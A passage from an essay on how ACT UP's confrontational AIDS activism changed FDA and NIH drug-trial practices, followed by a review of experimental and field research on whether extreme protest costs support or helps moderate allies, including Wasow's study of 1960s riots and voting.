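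One of Kramer's complaints concerned aerosolised pentamidine, an inhaled drug that prevents a pneumonia common in people with AIDS. Researchers in Fauci's network had rated it a high priority in February 1987 but didn't begin recruiting patients until June 1988. Meanwhile, community doctors and patients in New York and San Francisco ran their own trials. In 1989 the FDA approved the drug for preventing this pneumonia. According to Epstein, this was the first time the agency had relied solely on data from community-based research. Kramer was less reliable about other drugs. Of six untested drugs he named as top priorities, only erythropoietin became a standard treatment, and it is used for anaemia rather than against the virus.

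On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They lay down beneath cardboard tombstones with messages such as "I got the placebo", and Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader, climbed the building to hang a banner reading "Silence = Death". Police arrested about 175 people.

The organisers had prepared as carefully for reporters' questions as for the cameras. They gave protesters a handbook of about 40 pages on drug approval and the press a kit explaining their demands. Protesters held signs naming their home states so that reporters could find someone local to interview. When ACT UP members met FDA officials two weeks later, they raised a handful of priorities instead of their full list of demands. David Barr, a lawyer who attended, said the protest had let them "show our firepower".

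ACT UP then turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government medical research agency that includes Fauci's institute. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, explains that activists had realised faster approval was little use if there were few drugs to approve. In May 1990, more than 1,000 people protested at NIH headquarters. They wanted researchers to test more drugs, including some for the infections that kill people with AIDS, and to admit more women and people of colour to trials. Activists also served Kool-Aid at researchers' public lectures to liken the researchers to Jim Jones, the cult leader who orchestrated the mass suicide at Jonestown, Guyana.

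### Learning to design a trial

Few of the activists who studied the science had any training in it. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing scripts for a film company when he joined ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught new recruits. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, read a foot-high stack of papers about one drug roughly ten times before she understood them.

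In Epstein's account, the activists won credibility partly by learning this vocabulary. Once they could discuss a trial in the researchers' terms, researchers felt bound by their own professional norms to answer them. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk, but said Harrington later became "a very sophisticated important contributor". In Hornsey and Imani's experiments, expertise did not earn foreign critics a better hearing. But the activists could also claim to speak for patients, and no trial could succeed unless patients enrolled and followed its rules.

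The activists' moral arguments were often scientific ones too. They said it was unfair to keep women, drug users and Black and Latino patients out of trials, and that a trial limited to white gay men might not show how a drug worked in anyone else. By 1989, Black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the government's trials. Researchers who wanted uniform groups had to defend themselves on both moral and scientific grounds.

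Activists also took sides in an existing dispute among trial specialists. Some specialists preferred tightly controlled experiments on similar patients, while others wanted trials to reflect ordinary medical practice, where patients differ and take several drugs at once. ACT UP's demands matched the second view. At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the institute's AIDS trials, picked up an ACT UP critique, though she was "almost afraid" to approach the men handing it out. Much of it dismayed her, but she found many of its suggestions sensible and soon began inviting activists to her statisticians' working group.

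David Byar, a cancer statistician in that group, agreed with the activists that patients could take other medicines during a trial if researchers had randomised it properly, because randomisation should spread the users of those medicines roughly evenly between the treatment groups. He also persuaded some activists that a placebo is sometimes the quickest way to get an answer that helps patients. Jim Eigo of ACT UP had once seen no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could settle an important question.

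### What changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 1987 | The FDA proposes wider access to unapproved drugs for patients with life-threatening illnesses |
| July 1988 | The FDA lets patients import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use |
| October 1988 | The FDA issues a rule to speed the testing and approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses |
| June 1989 | Fauci endorses "parallel track", which offers experimental drugs to patients who can't join a trial |
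| 1989–1990 | Activists join the statisticians' working group and then the committees that oversee government AIDS trials |
| October 1990 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes two articles by researchers calling for more flexible trials |
| 1992 | The government formally adopts parallel track, and the FDA adopts accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug on early indicators of benefit |

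Parallel track is the strongest evidence of the activists' influence. Eigo and other New York members developed the idea, and Kramer discussed it privately with Fauci in Montreal. Fauci then said publicly that he had changed his mind, and that researchers did not need "to hold a gun to their heads" to make patients join trials. Delaney had made the same argument to the specialists the year before, at a meeting Fauci attended.

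The two journal articles show how far the activists' ideas had spread. Byar and other statisticians called for looser entry rules and said that patients' organisations should help plan trials. Thomas Merigan, who ran government AIDS trials at Stanford, wrote that nobody in a trial should go without treatment for other infections. Cancer researchers already followed many of these practices, so the activists had mainly helped bring them into AIDS research.

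### What the targets later said

In 1989 Fauci told the *Washington Post* that scientists and activists had once been disgusted with each other, but that much of the criticism was "absolutely valid". In a later interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that Kramer's letter "really got my attention", but he had begun listening to the activists before it appeared. Kramer and Fauci became friends. According to NextDraft's *Larry, Tony, and the Health of a Nation*, which summarises a *New York Times* interview with Fauci, Kramer would abuse him in public and then apologise in private, explaining that this was how to get things done. Democracy Now! quotes Fauci as saying that American medicine has two eras, "Before Larry and after Larry".

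Fauci gave his warmest accounts about thirty years after the letter, when he and Kramer were old friends, and memories of a quarrel tend to soften after a reconciliation. He also came out of the dispute better than the other targets. Cooper, whom some activists called the "Ice Queen", might have described the dispute differently.

Some researchers resented the activists' manners less than their claim to represent patients. Donald Abrams, a gay doctor who led community trials in San Francisco, asked what right they had to speak for a community he also belonged to. Paul Volberding, who ran one of the main AZT trials, criticised Project Inform for running its own study of a drug derived from a Chinese cucumber, after two participants in the study fell into comas.

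In 1989, Louis Lasagna chaired a government committee on drug approval that heard testimony from patient groups. He remembered a well-dressed, well-behaved woman dying of breast cancer, who spoke moderately about the need for new treatments. He also remembered about fifty AIDS activists dangling their watches to show that time was running out. But the activists' thorough preparation struck him too, and he said they seemed to have read everything he had written and quoted whatever suited them.

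One breast cancer organiser in the San Francisco area said that AIDS activists had turned an archaic system around "while we have been quietly dying". Groups for other illnesses copied ACT UP's methods in the early 1990s. But their earlier lack of influence does not show that politeness had held them back, because AIDS was a new and frightening epidemic that killed many people in their twenties and thirties, and it struck communities that were already politically organised.

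### Other reasons for the changes

ACT UP can't take credit for the first change in the table, which the FDA proposed in March 1987, the month ACT UP was founded. The Reagan administration wanted less regulation, and conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal* had long argued that the FDA kept useful drugs from the public. On the day of the 1988 protest, the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan told Staley on television that he agreed with him about access to drugs.

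Although WETA presents the October 1988 rule as a response to that month's FDA protest, the agency must have begun writing it earlier, because such a rule takes longer than a week to write. Vice President George Bush, who chaired a White House task force on cutting regulation and was running for president, had asked the FDA in August to find ways to speed approvals. Kramer's letter and earlier protests may have influenced that request. The October protest came too late to do so, but it may have affected when the FDA announced the rule and how much reporters wrote about it.

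Patients were also breaking the law in ways officials found hard to stop. "Buyers clubs" in several cities imported unapproved drugs and sold them cheaply. Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, said he allowed personal imports in 1988 because he did not want to rob dying people of hope. He announced the policy to a hostile crowd of about 1,000 at a gay health conference, but he had already planned to announce it there.

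The activists' social position helped them too. In a survey of 413 members of the New York group, 80% were men, 78% were white, and 35% had done some postgraduate study. Many had time to read journals in the evenings and were used to arguing with professionals. Poorer patients with the same grievances would have found it harder to sound like the researchers' colleagues.

Deregulation therefore explains much of the faster approval, but not the changes to trials. Conservatives wanted the FDA to demand less proof, and had no particular interest in who joined a trial or whether participants could take medicine for pneumonia. The activists supplied the arguments for those changes, some statisticians already agreed, and researchers needed volunteers. The activists' harshness probably helped them get meetings, as Barr believed, but in the meetings they made detailed arguments and were often polite.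 Because the same group protested and attended the meetings, historians can't tell from the record whether knowledgeable activists would have got the meetings without the protests.

### The protest at St Patrick's Cathedral

On 10 December 1989, several thousand people demonstrated outside St Patrick's Cathedral in New York against Cardinal John O'Connor, who opposed abortion and teaching condom use to prevent AIDS. Some protesters went inside and disrupted Mass, and one crumbled a communion wafer. Police arrested 111 people. The mayor, the governor, newspapers and some gay leaders condemned the protest. Much of the coverage was about the wafer rather than condoms. O'Connor did not change his position.

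The outcry did not end the activists' work with scientists. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the two articles ten months later, and Merigan's praised the new partnership with patients. But others were more likely than researchers to take offence, and nobody measured how many Catholics, or sympathetic New Yorkers, turned against the cause.

The contrast with the FDA protest suggests that ACT UP's methods worked better on some targets than on others. The FDA and the NIH made decisions about drugs, and activists could tell them which decisions to change and how. Researchers also needed patients' cooperation. O'Connor was defending church doctrine and needed nothing from ACT UP, so its members had little to negotiate with after the protest.

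Harshness could also hurt allies. In the early 1990s the National Minority AIDS Council held a dinner to honour Donna Shalala, the new health secretary. Kramer demanded that the council withdraw the invitation, then came to the dinner and shouted her down. Paul Kawata, who led the council, says Shalala did not speak to him for the next two years.

### The Treatment Action Group

Success with researchers divided the activists. Members who attended government committees learned more, met powerful people and came to share some of their assumptions. Others suspected that officials were co-opting these members, and resented that many of those with access were white men. Some members of the New York group proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials. In early 1992 Harrington and others on its treatment committee left to form the Treatment Action Group, a smaller organisation that chose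 its own members. ACT UP's San Francisco chapter had already split in 1990.

Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had fundamentally co-opted the activists who worked with them. But Harrington recalled that the activists "lost innocence" after they began testifying to committees, because they now shared responsibility for what happened. Some activists also turned their anger on former allies. A poster headed *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci* repeated Kramer's charge of murder and attacked Project Inform for making Fauci its guest of honour.

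### Second thoughts about faster approval

The activists who had studied trials most closely also began to doubt what they had won. In August 1989, Fauci's institute stopped Volberding's trial of AZT in people who had the virus but no symptoms. Over about a year, 33 people on the placebo developed AIDS, compared with 11 on a low dose of AZT and 14 on a high dose. In March 1990 the FDA extended approval to infected people without symptoms, about 600,000 Americans. But the trial had ended too soon to show whether early treatment helped people live longer. Martin Hirsch, one of the researchers, later said that if they had continued the trial, they "would have been strung up on trees".

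British, Irish and French researchers did keep a similar trial going, although they let worried participants switch to AZT. In 1993 they reported that people who started AZT at once had lived no longer than those who waited until they fell ill, even though early treatment had raised their counts of T cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive.

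This was awkward for activists, who had urged the FDA to approve drugs based on T-cell counts without waiting for evidence on survival. The agency had approved two more drugs, ddI in 1991 and ddC in 1992, largely on that basis. In one trial, 56 people took ddC with AZT, and their T-cell counts rose sharply. The trial had no comparison group, but by late 1991 as many as 10,000 people may have been taking bootleg ddC, according to one buyers club's director. In 1993 a larger trial found that the combination was no better overall than AZT alone for patients who had already been taking AZT.

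Some activists concluded that they needed firmer evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs, protease inhibitors, until a large trial had shown what it did for patients. Other AIDS groups were furious and accused the group of abandoning the people it claimed to represent. The FDA approved saquinavir under its accelerated rules in December 1995. From 1996, combinations that included protease inhibitors sharply reduced AIDS deaths in the United States. For several years the faster process had mostly brought patients drugs that did little on their own, but by then it had benefited many of them.

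## Experiments on extreme protest and its effect on moderate allies

The protest at St Patrick's Cathedral may have turned people against ACT UP, or made milder AIDS groups look more reasonable. Researchers have since studied both effects by having volunteers read or watch accounts of more and less extreme protests. People generally think worse of extreme protesters. In some experiments they also think better of moderate groups that share the protesters' cause, but usually only slightly.

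Most of the protesters in these experiments block roads, damage property or throw stones, so the results apply only loosely to a critic who denounces colleagues at a meeting.

### Extreme protest and lost support

According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the psychologist Matthew Feinberg struggled to sympathise with protesters who had blocked his path on the Berkeley campus, even though he supported their cause. He later ran the experiments in *The activist's dilemma* with Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. They called a protest extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both.

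*New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,399 participants in total. The researchers varied the movement as well as the protest. *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (McGuffin, 2020) lists protests about Donald Trump, police violence against Black people, abortion and animal rights, and protests on both sides of the gun control debate.

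In each experiment, some participants learned about a moderate protest and others about an extreme one by the same movement. In the working paper that became *The activist's dilemma*, animal rights activists either marched peacefully outside a testing laboratory or broke in and released the animals. In another of the paper's experiments, a Black Lives Matter march either did or did not include a violent chant. The chant is the closest these experiments come to testing harsh speech, but it is much harsher than most criticism of colleagues.

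In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protest was extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Participants' politics made little difference. An article by Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who kept Trump supporters from reaching a rally. The researchers had expected people to be more forgiving of their own side.

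The most worrying result for activists came from the Trump experiment, in which participants who watched news coverage of the road block became more willing to support Trump. Feinberg described this to Dolan as "almost like a backlash".

The researchers propose that moral disapproval leads to lost support in steps. In the pesticide case, these might begin when campaigners block the road to the plant. A resident who worries about the wells thinks it is wrong to trap drivers who have nothing to do with the pesticide. She feels less connected to the campaigners, stops seeing them as people like herself, and withdraws her support.

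In all six experiments, lower identification with the movement statistically explained the lower support. The researchers tested the full chain in the last three.

Dislike seems to matter more here than it did in the experiments on confronting people about bias. Participants in those experiments could resent a critic and still correct their own answers, but someone reading about a protest is mostly deciding whether to side with the protesters.

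Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff allow for exceptions, noting that several revolutions won broad support despite extreme tactics and that people may judge protesters less harshly when the opponent is a repressive dictatorship. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren’t The Same* adds that if police violently suppress a protest, public opinion may move towards the protesters even if their tactics were extreme. The experiments did not include such reactions by the authorities.

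### What activists expect

Activists may not know that they face this dilemma. In an exploratory study, the researchers surveyed 121 activists chosen from 2,000 applicants. All but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take part in extreme protest, and the activists generally believed it would increase popular support for their cause. An earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, also found that activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected the tactics to win people over.

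The researchers suspect that committed activists overestimate how much other people care about the issue. A campaigner who thinks about contaminated wells every day may assume that a driver delayed by a protest will understand why the road is closed.

The researchers acknowledge that people who think change is nearly impossible may use extreme protest to express anger rather than to persuade the public. Results about public support are not an argument against protest with that purpose.

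### When radicals help moderates

Benjamin Lay may have made gentler Quakers look reasonable, but historians can't compare the 1730s with and without him. Willer, Feinberg and the sociologist Brent Simpson designed experiments that make this kind of comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two of them, with 2,772 participants in all.

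Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers described the first as having either peaceful or radical tactics and either moderate or radical demands. The description of the second, a moderate group, was the same for everyone.

In the animal rights experiment, with 1,116 people, the group with radical tactics blocked traffic, covered streets and meat trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. Its radical demand was an end to all human use of animals, and its moderate demand was better farm conditions and less meat eating. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 people, the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. They demanded an end to fossil fuel use, either entirely within a year or only in cars and buildings over 15 years.

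Radical tactics hurt the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. Support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates rose by the same fraction of a standard deviation, from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale. Participants in that experiment also said they were more willing to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions.

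Radical demands did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals and 4.46 when it wanted reform. If the pesticide chemist politely demanded a ban on all pesticides, she might therefore lose support without making her colleague look more reasonable. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its stated aims, because a group can word its aims to make a good impression.

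The researchers attribute the moderates' gain to contrast. People who had just read about stone-throwing saw the peaceful climate group as less radical, rating its tactics 14.9 out of 100 instead of 19.1. They also identified with it more, and this statistically explained their greater support.

The design may exaggerate this effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, so the difference was obvious. If the two news stories appeared weeks apart, people might remember only that climate activists throw stones. A movement's opponents also have a strong incentive to tell the public that the two groups are the same.

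Real radicals also often combine extreme tactics with extreme demands. In the experiments, moderates gained less support when the radicals did this, though the differences could be due to chance. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 points when their demands were radical too. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 points with moderate demands and 2.6 points with radical ones.

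### Support for the protesters, their allies and the cause

Suppose one group blockades a pesticide plant and another petitions, both to get the pesticide withdrawn. A researcher could measure residents' support for the blockaders, for the petitioners or for the withdrawal. Residents might turn against the blockaders and towards the petitioners at the same time.

The two main findings can both be true because the experiments gave participants different options. In *The activist's dilemma*, participants judged one movement by one protest, and their support fell when the protest was extreme. Simpson and colleagues also described a second, more moderate group that participants could support instead.

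The findings do conflict on support for the cause. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced people's intention to eat less meat or their support for climate policies. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that everyone in their experiments also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that not all of the cause's supporters were radical.

Newer experiments haven't settled how extreme protest affects moderate allies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 British adults. Participants read about climate protesters who either held a peaceful rally or blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme protesters lost support. The researchers found no evidence that support also fell for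 the wider climate movement or its cause, though samples of this size would often miss a small loss.

In an article republished by Informed Comment (2022), the psychologist Colin Davis reports that people in his experiments could dislike protesters without supporting their demands any less. But the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports lower support for both the movement and climate policies.

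The effect may depend on how settled people's opinions are. According to Stanford's article, an extreme protest is unlikely to change views on a cause that people have long debated in moral terms, such as abortion. If so, a harsh campaign about an unfamiliar pesticide could do more damage than one about a familiar controversy, because people would have little else to judge the cause by.

### A large gain in one study and a small one in the next

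In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments without knowing Simpson and colleagues' results. They also tested whether radicals look worse next to moderates than next to other radicals, by having some participants read about two violent groups.

In the British study, 485 people read an invented newspaper article about protests against a university that was cutting back on environmentally friendly food. One group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. The other, SuperGreens, behaved peacefully in some versions of the article. In others, it harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference was half a standard deviation, more than three times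 the gain that Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the violent SuperGreens was about equally low whether the other group was peaceful or violent.

The American study, with 455 people, was about a campaign to ban fracking, and its results were nearly the reverse. The moderate group gained only 0.16 standard deviations from having a violent ally, a gain that could be due to chance. The violent group lost 0.54 standard deviations when the article paired it with a peaceful group instead of another violent one.

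Participants who cared most about the environment turned against the violent group more than other participants did. They were also the only ones who gave the peaceful group significantly more support when its ally was violent. The people most offended by a harsh advocate's methods may therefore be those who already share her concerns.

In December 2025, Kane repeated the British study's main comparison with 127 Americans and found almost no gain for the moderates (*Replication of The Radical Flank*, 2025). The table shows the five results on one scale.

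| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, British study | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, American study | 305 | 0.16 |
| Kane, American replication | 127 | 0.03 |

The British result is an outlier. Kane recruited enough people to detect a gain of that size, so the replication is evidence against it, at least among Americans. But an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 requires about 1,600 people, so Kane's result is compatible with that smaller effect. Kane also notes that the British participants were more conservative and more often women. The best guess from these five results is that a violent ally helps moderates a little, as long as people hear about both groups.

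According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals often help moderates but are more likely to hurt them when violence is involved. This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which moderates benefited alongside people who threw stones or injured a guard. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two separate groups, whereas people outside the laboratory may not know that there are two groups, or may think they are working together.

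### Moderates who distance themselves

The preprint *They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian non-activists, representative of the population by age, gender and region. The presence of radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group, but only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. Participants saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more.

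The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments neither condemned nor endorsed the radicals, and still gained slightly more support. Silence may therefore be enough when the two groups are obviously different, and endorsing the radicals looks riskier.

Dasch and colleagues' American study complicates the advice to moderates. Its participants read that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no such history. If public disagreement reliably helped moderates, they should have gained more in the American study, but they gained less. The researchers suggest that the history of the split may have contributed to the difference. Readers may also care less about an old disagreement than about a moderate group publicly condemning what radicals have just done.

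Distancing may also shift some of the damage to the radicals, who lost support in the American study when the article contrasted them with peaceful former colleagues. This matters when the two sides still need each other. The AI protest group PauseAI, for example, has to decide how to talk about the more confrontational Stop AI.

In the pesticide case, the chemist's colleague could tell a reporter that he would never call the plant engineers culpable. The Austrian result suggests that newspaper readers might then support him more. But the participants were members of the public whom nobody had accused, so the result doesn't show that the engineers would support him more too. He might also lose the chemist's trust, and with it any chance of persuading her to soften her remarks.

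### The value of attention

In 2022, climate activists threw tomato soup at a Van Gogh painting in London, and commentators cited *The activist's dilemma* as evidence that the stunt had hurt their cause. Ozden, in *Why I could be wrong about SoupGate*, objected that the experiments leave out the main reason for such stunts. Researchers show every participant a protest, so extreme and moderate protests reach the same number of people. Outside the laboratory, far more people usually hear about an extreme protest.

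Ozden suggests multiplying a protest's average effect on the people who see it by the number who do. The invented figures below illustrate this with public support for withdrawing the pesticide, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented protest | People who hear about it | Average change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful march | 10,000 | +2 points | +20,000 |
| Blockade that helps slightly | 1,000,000 | +0.5 points | +500,000 |
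| Blockade that hurts slightly | 1,000,000 | −0.5 points | −500,000 |

An experimenter who compared the march with the blockade would find the blockade less effective per person in either case, by 1.5 points or by 2.5. Yet because the blockade reaches more people, its total effect is 25 times as large as the march's, whether it helps slightly or hurts slightly. A larger audience can therefore make up for a weaker effect on each person only if that effect is positive.

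To learn whether a protest has a positive effect, researchers need a comparison group that sees no protest. Ozden points out that only one of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* had one. When he raised this, Willer replied that activists usually choose between kinds of protest, not between protesting and doing nothing. That is reasonable for planning a campaign, but comparing kinds of protest doesn't show whether an extreme protest does harm or just less good than a march.

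The experiment with the comparison group was about Trump, and in it the extreme protest did worse than no protest. Ozden thinks it is a poor guide to other disruptive protests because the reporter in the video said the protesters were causing motorists to drive into oncoming traffic. He cites a study by Bugden (2020) in which civil disobedience raised support for the climate movement more than no protest did, but less than peaceful protest. He also mentions a 2020 study by Shuman and colleagues whose results favoured disruptive protest over none. The effect on each viewer seems to be positive for some disruptive protests and negative for others.

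Ozden was unsure whether the soup protest had helped or hurt the cause. Among the researchers he respected, Willer and Winnifred Louis thought it had hurt, while Dana Fisher was more positive. He agreed that some acts go too far, such as pouring human faeces on a British veteran's memorial.

The multiplication also assumes that people who hear about the blockade learn something about the wells, but coverage of a protest may not explain its cause. According to Climate Matters, German news coverage of the Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, focused mainly on extremism and crime. Coverage of Fridays for Future, which organises school strikes and marches, more often dealt with the protesters' demands.

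Ozden suggests that a stunt's main effect may be to produce a few deeply committed activists, a change that would not show up in average support across a million viewers.

Backlash against extreme protest may also fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests can worsen attitudes towards animals in the short term, but that other research by the group suggests this effect does not last. If attention to the cause outlasted annoyance at the protest, an extreme protest could look harmful in an experiment and still help later. Experiments that measure opinion within minutes can't test this.

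Feinberg and his colleagues accept that attention is valuable, especially to a little-known movement. They suggest that such a movement might start with extreme protests and become more moderate once it is known. Their experiments did not test that sequence, and a movement that tried it would have to overcome the reputation it gained from its early protests.

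## Protest measured in the field

Some researchers have studied the effects of protest outside the laboratory, using donations, election results, news archives and surveys taken around real events. They can follow opinion for weeks or years, but they can't assign protests to some towns and not others, so they need another way to estimate what would have happened without the protest. That estimate is usually the weakest part of the study.

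### Who gave money to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 and applied it to the American civil rights movement. He expanded the argument in a 1988 book. Many people believed that Black radicals had harmed the movement by provoking a white backlash. Haines reasoned that if they were right, moderate organisations should have lost donations as the radicals became more prominent.

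*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, describes its method. Haines ranked seven organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and collected figures on the money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources such as foundations, churches, unions and the government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had prompted white donors to support the moderates.

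Haines made a similar argument about legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met long-standing demands of moderate groups. In his view, officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones.

The financial evidence is weaker than it looks. Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. Haines has no income data for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, though both are important to his argument. Donations to the movement as a whole also rose sharply in the 1960s, so moderate groups might have received more money anyway.

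According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans grew from 2.5% to 40% of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending between 1965 and 1970. This fits Haines's theory, but the foundation also had its own reasons to give more, as it had new leaders in those years and its staff were pressing for more support for racial justice.

Haines's "radicals" also included groups that were nonviolent for much of the period. SNCC organised sit-ins, and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference ranked third most radical. If radicals did bring money to the moderates, peaceful confrontation may have been part of the reason.

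### Riots, rain and the 1968 election

In 2020 the political scientist Omar Wasow published a study that analyzed nonviolent and violent protest separately. He compared American counties in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, using the Democratic share of the vote as a rough measure of support for civil rights. He counted a county as exposed to a protest if one had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. He limited some analyses to counties that were at least 90% white so that the results would mostly reflect white voters.

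Wasow compared each county with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that stayed the same. He also matched counties exposed to protests with similar unexposed ones. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, and counties near violent ones moved away.

| Counties compared | Estimated change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|
| Near nonviolent protests, 1964–1972 | About +1.6 percentage points |
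| Near violent protests, 1964–1972 | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Near violent protests in April 1968, ordinary comparison | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Near violent protests in April 1968, using rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 |

These comparisons may still mislead, because racial tension might have been rising faster in some places than in others, causing riots and also turning white voters towards the Republicans. Riots and Republican gains would then occur together even if the riots changed nobody's vote.

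Wasow used rain to separate the effect of violent protest from that of local politics. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places. People are less likely to gather in the street when it rains, and rain does not depend on a county's politics, so some areas avoided violence that week partly by chance.

Wasow first used rainfall within 50 miles of each county to predict whether there would be a violent protest nearby. He then tested whether this predicted exposure was related to the county's vote in November. Counties where the weather made violent protest more likely moved further from the Democrats.

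As a check, he repeated the calculation with rain from early April, before the assassination, and from 11 to 30 April, when most of the violence was over. Rain in neither period predicted the vote. If rainy places had been more Democratic in 1968 for some other reason, rain in those periods should probably have predicted the vote too.

The method works only if that week's rain affected the election through violent protest and nothing else. But rain may have kept peaceful mourners at home too. Wasow's source for peaceful protests recorded few that month, but it also recorded few of the violent ones, so it can't show whether peaceful protests were rare. Hundreds of counties may also have shared the same storm, so one week's weather provides much less independent evidence than that many separate counties would. The rainfall estimates are three to five times as large as the ordinary ones. They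 are better evidence that the violence reduced the Democratic vote than of how much it did.

Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, using an estimate near the lower end, about two percentage points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. This result assumes that the votes Humphrey lost went to Nixon, although George Wallace was also running and appealing to white voters who resented the civil rights movement.

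Few voters saw a protest in person, so Wasow also studied how news of protests reached them. He collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers. The amount of nonviolent protest on one day helped predict the next day's headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, while violent protest helped predict headlines and speeches about riots. Nonviolent protest also predicted the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem, which rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, shortly before the March on Washington. Violent protest did not reliably predict public concern about disorder, perhaps because the polls were too infrequent.

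Newspapers wrote more about protests when police attacked the protesters. Those articles emphasised rights if the protesters stayed peaceful. If the protesters used violence, the articles emphasised disorder, whatever the police did. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to overreact.

Wasow's results are stronger evidence against violence than against harshness. Sit-ins and marches confronted people directly, and the marchers condemned segregation as a moral wrong, yet nearby white voters moved towards the party of civil rights. These voters were mostly bystanders, and the study doesn't show whether the store owners and sheriffs the protesters confronted changed their minds.

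Violence has not always cost a movement votes. In a 2019 study, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the 1992 riot in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for some education measures on the ballot. Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warned against applying Wasow's findings to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive and happened when racial tension was near its twentieth-century peak.

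### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

In a 2012 *Rolling Stone* article, McKibben, an American environmental writer, called fossil fuel companies "a rogue industry, reckless like no other force on Earth" and "Public Enemy Number One". His organisation, 350.org, helped students press universities to sell their investments in these companies. The campaign's stated goal was to take away the industry's "social license", meaning public tolerance of its business.

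The attack was confrontational and moralising, came from an outsider to the industry, and had little effect on the companies' share prices. Roberts (2017), in the Vox article *The McKibben effect*, reported that 749 institutions with $5.53 trillion in investments had joined the campaign by then, but doubted that it could do large companies much financial damage.

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study business and the environment, looked instead for an effect on the wider debate. They collected about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published between 2011 and 2015, built a network of the people, organisations and issues in the debate, and tracked how central each one was over time. An issue is central if it is connected to other well-connected issues. A carbon tax would be near the centre if it came up in coverage of elections, energy prices and storms, and at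 the edge if it came up only in specialist articles.

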